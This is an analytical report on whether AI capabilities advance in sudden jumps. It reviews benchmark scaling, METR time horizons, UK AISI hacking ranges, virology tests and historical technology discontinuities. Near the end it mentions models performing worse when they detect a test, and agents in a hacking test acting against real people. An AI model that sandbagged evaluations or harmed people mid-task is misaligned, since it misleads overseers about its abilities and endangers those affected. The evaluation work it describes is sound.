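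Suppose a model must get all 30 steps of a task right, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task with probability 0.9^30, or 4%. At 99% per step, the probability is 74%. The next table assumes that the error rate per step halves from one model to the next.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task | Log odds, whole task |
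|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 4% | 3.1 |
| 95% | 21% | 1.3 |
| 97.5% | 47% | 0.1 |
| 98.75% | 69% | −0.8 |

The error rate per step falls at a constant rate on a log scale, yet the success rate on the whole task stays near zero and then climbs by about 20 points or more with each model. Converting whole-task success to log odds makes this steady progress look as if it were slowing down, because the largest change comes at the start, between 0.1% and 4%. A small test may miss that change altogether. With 50 tasks, the 80% model would most likely complete none and the 90% model about two.

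Gaps between model sizes are somewhat like gaps between tests. Google's PaLM, one of the models in the 2022 paper, came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. An ability that appeared only in the largest version might have developed gradually somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, a nearly ninefold increase.

Jason Wei replied to the criticism in a 2023 blog post that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful. This is a fair reply when the question is about consequences. A break-in that needs 30 steps fails if any step fails, so its success rate can rise from 4% to 74% while the underlying skill improves by a modest, regular amount. The smooth measure can still serve as a warning, but only if testers know which steps to measure before the whole task becomes possible, and Schaeffer and colleagues found their measures afterwards.

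Some jumps remain even when scoring gives partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted ordinary text instead of by size. On several tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed near chance until prediction error fell below a certain level, and then rose. These rises were bends in a curve more than leaps. On the multiple-choice tests, the same bend appeared when credit depended on the probability the model assigned to each answer, so the scoring rule did not create it.

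Chance in training may explain other jumps. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, reports an experiment that trained many copies of the same small models and changed only the random starting point. At intermediate sizes, some copies learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size. A company that trains one large model of each size would see an ability as either present or absent, so its record could contain a real jump even though the odds of success rose steadily.

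On balance, Schaeffer and colleagues explained most of the early examples, and the general claim that abilities appear without warning has lost much of its support. There was never much doubt about the narrower claim that a useful skill can go from rare to reliable between two models.

### Joining many benchmarks

As with NIST's face photographs, a benchmark that is too easy or too hard cannot separate good models from bad ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their formula gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

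score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope controls how quickly scores change around that point. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the scores at once, with the difficulty of one easy benchmark set to zero. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

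GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%. The formula assumes that the log odds of a score rise linearly with capability on every benchmark, more steeply on some than on others. It does not assume that capability rises steadily over time, so it allows for jumps.

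The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues found that the rate rose in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

This method produces many false positives. On simulated data with no acceleration, it found one 38% of the time on average. With moderately noisy data, it usually detected a real doubling of pace within two or three months. The 2024 speed-up is therefore credible, partly because other measures also show it, but its date and size are uncertain.

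The researchers also checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend in a straight line. They deliberately chose the worst moment for such a forecast, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The forecast for the following year was only slightly too low, which is evidence against a large jump.

Epoch publishes a continuously updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot describe a model that is good at programming and poor at reading images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses pictures. Because the index averages across skills, it can hide a sudden jump in one of them.

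### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Models are usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the answers.

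The calculation resembles an Elo rating, with tasks in place of opponents:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated that the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks only a little over an hour long, so its success rate falls gradually.

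The 30-step example helps explain why METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of finishing about 7 steps in a row, and one that gets 99% right has an even chance of finishing about 69. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, the horizon would therefore double at about the same intervals. This is only an approximation, because real tasks do not divide into equal, independent steps.

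Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and about every four months from 2024 on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that put the doubling time at 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. A work week is around the top of the range that METR's Ajeya Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2026, according to her post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

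### How uncertain the long horizons are

The horizon estimates for the newest models are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) examined its method in March, when the suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. The confidence intervals often extended a factor of two in each direction. Excluding tasks with public text lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 7. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

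An analyst at METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which kept predicted success high on very long tasks, where there was little data to correct it. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply.

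The human times are rough too. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Most of the times in the newer suite are guesses. For judging jumps, the level of the time horizons matters less than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

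A more serious doubt concerns the speed-up of 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The conversion formula that Ho and colleagues use puts GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, at about 30. Models therefore crossed this easier range just when progress seemed to accelerate. However, the composite scale, which does not depend on human times, also shows a speed-up.

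The biggest recent step is also less dramatic than it first seemed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 12. At one doubling every seven months, this gain came about six months early. A horizon of 7 hours instead of 12 would have been one month early at that rate, and slightly late at one doubling every four months. To count as a jump under the ten-year rule, the horizon would have had to rise more than 100,000-fold, from 5 hours to over three centuries of full-time work.

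### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developers train it to do this by rewarding it when the final answer is right. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. From then until late 2025, every model that set a new record on the composite scale was a reasoning model.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's smooth trend combines gains from two technologies. They model the horizon as the product of a base component, which reflects a model's size and general training, and a component for trained reasoning. Each follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In their estimate, the base curve passed its turning point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. They prove that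 a product of such curves, staggered in time, keeps rising until the last one passes its turning point. On this view, progress looked exponential only because reasoning arrived as gains from older methods slowed, and it would flatten without another breakthrough.

The two-part model's fit to past data is weak support for it. Its squared error was about 40% lower than that of METR's exponential, but it had more adjustable parameters and was tested only on the language models it had been fitted to. The comparison also measured error in plain time rather than its logarithm, which METR fits, so the few most recent language models dominated the result. A single S-curve fit better than either.

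Later results count against that single curve. Its turning point was in June 2025, and an S-curve is at half its ceiling at that point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 passed that within about six months, even with the public tasks left out. METR had changed its suite in between, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is wide. The two-part version stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026 and predicted a plateau after that. The November figures show no sign of one, though only a few months have passed.

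Testing models without letting them write out any reasoning gives a rough view of the base component alone. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of only about 3 minutes under this condition, and that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Written reasoning and tools clearly account for most of what models can now do on long tasks. But the slower trend continued after 2024, when the base curve should have leveled off. These models had also been through reasoning training, which may have improved their answers even when they could not write out their reasoning.

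GPT-6 Astra then rose well above this slower trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, the rise from 3 minutes represents 2.3 to 3.7 years of progress within months. Of the language model results here, this one most resembles a sudden jump, although the model had nearly saturated the test and the wider plausible range ran from 8 minutes to an hour.

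The gain when reasoning models arrived in 2024 was smaller than that. On the composite scale, o1-mini scored 2.16, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 1.81, the highest of the earlier models that Ho and colleagues list. The table compares this gain with three baseline rates, after subtracting the 12 weeks between the two releases.

| Baseline | Units a year | How early o1-mini came |
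|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2023–2024 | 0.17 | 1.9 years |
| Fitted trend before April 2024 | 0.352 | 9 months |
| Fitted trend after April 2024 | 0.689 | 3 months |

None of these is close to ten years, and no later model on the list made as large a step. But the gains continued, and by August 2025 GPT-5 was about 15 months ahead of the pre-2024 trend. So reasoning models account for all or a large part of a speedup in progress, which began with a noticeable step.

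It is harder to tell how much of the change they caused, because the fitted speed-up began five months before they appeared. That early start may be an artefact, since Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend and no steps, which can bend before a sudden rise. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already improved on earlier models by the summer of 2024 without this kind of training. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that a single smooth curve fits the results on WeirdML, a separate machine learning benchmark, well from June 2023 to February 2026. This is only modest support for a gradual change, because language models estimated the human times for that study.

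### The pace since late 2025

Progress may have sped up again. METR studied internal evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that capabilities had advanced since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

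In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fit a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by faster progress is harder to rule out when there are few models on each side. The distinction matters for future progress because a larger model is a single step, while faster research would keep adding to the pace. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

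### Work without an answer key

Nearly all these measures use tasks whose answers a program can check, and reasoning training works best on the same kind of task. The latest METR suite therefore includes some tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design a test of AI that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was nevertheless "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

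Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own researchers had assigned. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 and 41 times too long. Naam extrapolated the estimates from Epoch's index, so the exact ratios are debatable, but other evidence also suggests that such estimates are too long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its index.

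## Tests of hacking and biology skill

The abilities that could do the most harm have some of the shortest test records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured hacking skill since 2023, thirty years after the first face recognition program in NIST's record. There is even less data on biology skill. Only a few models have comparable scores, and there is little evidence from real laboratories.

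### Hacking scores since 2023

AISI uses two kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, it has to link dozens of steps into a complete attack on a simulated network of many machines.

In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, and before April 2025 none could complete an expert-level one. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The increase in log odds can't be calculated from a score of zero, but if the best model had passed 1% of attempts in April 2025, the log odds of success would have risen by 5.6 in a year. That is between the two rates measured on the mathematics test FrontierMath, so hacking scores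 have probably risen about as fast as scores in advanced mathematics.

AISI also estimates time horizons, here the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks.

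The newest horizons are much less certain, because AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon. The suite's tasks are also too short to measure a jump equal to ten years of progress. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, and even at the slower doubling time, a 45-fold rise is less than four years of progress.

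AISI's first cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. The change was less abrupt than that first completion suggests, because Opus 4.6 had already reached 28 steps in its best attempt. In a later NIST test, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, so this range too can measure little further improvement.

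### Whether Mythos broke the trend

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, citing a large increase in its capabilities. Two estimates of that increase differed widely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one scale and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from the month after the announcement, fitted a trend to each test separately and took the median across tests. It also examined two indexes of general capability.

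| Measure | Mythos Preview, months ahead of trend | GPT-5.5, months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, Epoch AI | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Hacking tests, *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.4 (90th percentile 4.8) |
| General capability, Anthropic's models only | 5 to 7 | – |
| General capability, all developers | 1 to 2 | – |

The disagreement is partly due to timing. The blog post appeared when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equal, before AISI had results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished.

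The rest comes mostly from the choice of tests. The blog post's best evidence against a large gain was CyberGym, a test in which models try to crash programs that have known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, both close to the trend. But Epoch AI suspects that models have nearly reached the highest score possible on CyberGym. Much of the lead in Epoch AI's analysis came from newer tests, where scores had more room to rise. A median across tests also gives little weight to a very large gain on a minority of them.

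Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the version that Anthropic's partners received. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model 7 months ahead of the trend has a horizon almost three times as long as expected. That is a large step for one model, but even 13 months, the top of the interval, is far from a jump.

The gain was also uneven. A hacker has to find a weakness and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI found a clear advance in writing exploits, but could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding weaknesses. The number of serious flaws reported by twenty-one organizations in May 2026 was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but heavier spending could explain much of that increase, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. In curl, a program that experts and earlier AI tools had already checked thoroughly, Mythos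 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis, reports that progress on the company's own general index became between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast, depending on which model is chosen as the breakpoint in the trend. A company can also beat its own trend by catching up with competitors, as Rank One did in face recognition. This may be why the lead shrinks when the comparison includes every developer.

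CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete cyberattacks, has a short series of scores for models from several developers. Epoch AI collected most of the scores, and the last comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date | Model | Success rate | Log odds of failure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | 0.9 |
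| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | 1.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | 0.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | −0.4 |

Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, lowering the log odds of failure by 0.34 in two months. At that pace, the step from Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Astra would have taken five or six months, but it took about three. GPT-6 Astra was therefore only about two or three months ahead of the recent pace on this test, though two models are a poor baseline for estimating that pace.

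### Zero Energy

The most abrupt result in the hacking record is on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route that designers planted for models to find, and its security controls are stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

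This can't be expressed in years of progress because the method needs at least two earlier scores, and the only one available is zero. Counting only complete solutions also hides how far GPT-5.6 Sol got through the attack before failing.

Irregular's FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, allows a finer comparison of the same two generations. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. In log odds, the gains were 2.3, 0.9 and 1.1. These are large steps for a single generation, but GPT-5.6 Sol already had some of the skill. It also did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels were a poor guide to how difficult it found them.

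Time and cost can still show improvement once every run succeeds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded on every run, but GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open models

Developers can also lower a hacking score on purpose. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026).

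The full gain over the predecessor was 3.0 in log odds, and removing the material took away 0.8, leaving about three-quarters of the improvement. This suggests that most of the hacking ability measured by the test came from more general skill, such as programming, or from material that the filter missed. The result also means that a change in a developer's data policy can produce a step in a series of scores.

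Kimi K3.1 Pro matters more than its score suggests because Moonshot published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the best open model was about four months behind by release date, or five by the date Kimi's weights were published.

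In July, AISI found that China's open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on capture-the-flag tasks. In 2025, open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. The gap looked wider on The Last Ones, a full cyber range. In NIST's test on that range, Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11, which put Kimi K3 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and far behind the leading American models. An abrupt gain in closed models can therefore be an early warning of what open models may do some months later, though the lag depends on the test.

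### Scores and real attacks

The harm observed so far has changed less abruptly than the scores. In November 2026, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

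The next month, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described models' abilities in much stronger terms. The two assessments are compatible. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards switched off, and few attackers have such access. The rise in attacks also began before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so weaker models must have been enough to start it. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, most of them were against poorly protected targets, and the attackers had little need for the skills that Zero Energy measures.

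The older ranges are also easier than a well-run company network. They have no defenders watching for intruders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones showed AISI that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. Zero Energy removes some of these doubts because the models got through stronger controls using routes that nobody had planted. But a test score measures what a model can do when someone directs it at a target, while the number of attacks also depends on who has the model, what they want and how quickly defenders repair their systems.

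### Virology scores

Biology tests range from exam questions to laboratory work. The clearest scores come from the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. On a set of virology questions with images, written by the nonprofit SecureBio, human experts averaged 22.1%. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 57.4% in April. The gain is 0.37 in log odds over two months, but two scores are too few to show whether a gain of that size is normal.

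Other results in the system card were mixed. On two longer virology tasks, scores rose from 0.79 with Opus 4.6 to 0.81 with Mythos Preview, and from 0.91 to 0.94. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the level of notable capability, so a record of only passes and failures would show Mythos Preview suddenly passing the first task, which Opus 4.6 had failed by 0.01. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order.

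Anthropic also tested whether models helped people write a plan for a demanding virology procedure. Participants had doctorates in biology but no weapons expertise, and each could spend up to 16 hours on the task. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. People working with Opus 4.5 made 5.6 on average, those with Opus 4.6 made 6.6 and those with Mythos Preview made 4.3. The apparent setback with Opus 4.6 may be chance, because the groups had only 10 to 12 people each. The Opus 4.5 group could also spread its work over four days instead of three. The best plan had two critical errors.

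Complete success comes late here, as in the 30-step example for language models. If the 18 possible errors were independent and equally likely, a model averaging 6.6 errors per plan would have a 0.03% chance of producing a flawless plan, and one averaging 4.3 would have a 0.7% chance. At 1.8 errors, which Anthropic had set as the level of notable capability, the chance would be 15%. The average error count is therefore a better early warning than the number of flawless plans, which was zero for every model.

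Experts who questioned Mythos Preview directly gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, which meant it saved them meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the rating for insights that few experts could provide. They praised its ability to summarize research across several fields, but found that it was overconfident and too often suggested complicated approaches. In another trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic event. Graders found technical gaps even in the best plans and judged the results similar to those from earlier models, although Mythos Preview had scored higher on virology questions.

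### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices carried out tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

Practical help can lag behind test scores partly because test questions measure only some of the work. Virologists average 22% on SecureBio's test yet can do laboratory work, so their competence must rest largely on things the test does not measure. A novice has to handle equipment and notice when something has gone wrong, and a model can advise on a mistake only if the novice describes or shows it.

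Weak manual skill can hide almost all the benefit of better advice. Suppose a procedure has five steps that depend on knowledge and five that depend on manual skill, and a novice gets each knowledge step right 70% of the time and each manual step right 40% of the time. The novice completes the procedure in 0.2% of attempts. A model whose advice lets the novice get every knowledge step right raises this to only 1%, although a written test would show a gain from 70% to 100%. If practice or better equipment later raised success on each manual step to 90%, the same advice would raise completion from 10% to 59%.

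The trial found no significant difference, but it could also have missed a real one because of its size. If it had two equal groups and 5% of unaided novices completed the tasks, it would detect a rise to 15% only about half the time. The result is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

Hong and colleagues also tested models from mid-2025, which are now old. Opus 4.6 was out by the time their paper appeared, and Mythos Preview followed two months later, so the trial cannot show how much current models would help a novice. A laboratory trial needs people, equipment and months of work, while a question test takes hours, so the most realistic evidence will usually come from models that developers have already replaced. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of how hands-on laboratory skill affects the risk.

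### Changing test conditions

Apart from the small number of models, the main weakness of the hacking series is that tests quickly become too easy to measure further progress. On the hacking test Cybench, NIST measured scores of 16.7% for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and 73.5% for GPT-5, released that August. By April 2026, Mythos Preview's score left essentially no room for improvement. In June 2026, Epoch AI still listed ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, among the benchmarks with room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score on it, SecurityWeek reported.

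Testers have also allowed models more tokens over time. AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens on its beginner tasks, 50 million on its advanced ones and 100 million on The Last Ones. Newer models gain more from a high limit, so a low fixed limit understates recent progress. Raising the limit over the years overstates progress, because some of the improvement then comes from the extra tokens. Even with the same limit, the cost can differ between models, since GPT-5.5 costs a quarter to a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview.

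Security rules can also interrupt a series. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a hacking test. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An agent with fewer online tools may score lower even if its skill has not changed, so results from before and after the pause are not strictly comparable.

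Refusals can hide progress altogether. In tests of whether models can be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Someone who tested only the public versions could see hacking scores fall from one model to the next even though underlying ability had risen sharply. AISI's Zero Energy runs and many of Anthropic's biology tests avoid this problem by using versions without the usual safeguards.

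Removing safeguards does not reveal a model's full ability if the model performs worse whenever it detects signs of a test. Anthropic says that, late in its work on Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' abilities. If testers missed an ability for several generations of models, it could grow gradually and still appear in the record as a jump once they found a way to measure it.

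## How often jumps occur and what precedes them

No AI record examined so far contains a clear jump, and several are too short to show one. Other technologies have much longer histories, so they are better evidence of how often jumps occur.

### AI Impacts' survey

The largest attempt to count jumps is AI Impacts' survey of technological trends. Its researchers started with about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. They asked on Facebook and Quora for cases, offered a bounty for good ones and searched online for steep graphs. They then looked for measures with historical data, favouring those that seemed likely to contain a jump and skipping those that nobody cares about.

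AI Impacts' final set contained 38 trends (37 by one count). Fifteen events clearly departed from an established trend, which AI Impacts calls "robust". *Cases of discontinuous technological progress* lists ten that came more than a century earlier than the trend predicted and five that came between ten and a hundred years earlier.

| Event | Date | What it improved | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
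| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | about 8,500 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
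| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude | 227 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | highest working temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | bridge span | 132 |
| Burj Khalifa | 2009 | building height | 90 |
| HMS *Warrior* | 1860 | size of Royal Navy ships | 77 |
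| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | tallest standing structure | 54 |
| Pellets shot into space | 1957 | altitude | 35 |
| Fairey Delta 2 (aircraft) | 1956 | airspeed | 19 |

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. But the first planes flew a few hundred feet and the crossing was about 1,600 miles, so planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. When a modified bomber finally flew across, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace thinks someone could have predicted the similar jump from the first intercontinental missile by watching rocket speeds. A missile that coasts for most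 of its flight needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean.

Nuclear weapons were a different kind of jump because they used a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT per kilogram to just under twice. The 1945 bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 on other reasonable baselines.

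The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons disappears when power is measured per dollar. In 2014 prices, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development costs included. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, though a finished conventional bomb would have cost more.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, adds that people who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually have a different sudden change in mind, in which a pile of nuclear fuel goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds fuel. This change happens within one device and would not by itself put the device far ahead of earlier explosives.

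### Why the looser count is much higher

The survey found 88 results that came more than ten years early, but its researchers judged only 20 of them robust. An earlier version counted 68. The 88 results came from 63 events, because one event can break several related records. The Empire State Building, for example, counts four times, once for each way of defining the tallest structure.

Many of the other results depend on a poor baseline. Columbus's second voyage came 1,465 years ahead of a trend based on almost no earlier data. Rouen Cathedral became the tallest standing structure in 1876 by adding less than four metres to the record, yet it counts as about 300 years early because the baseline is the average growth in height since 10,000 BC, about a centimetre a year.

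Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one robust jump of more than a century of progress. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper bound on the rate in similar technologies, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. The true rate could still be higher, because AI Impacts studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

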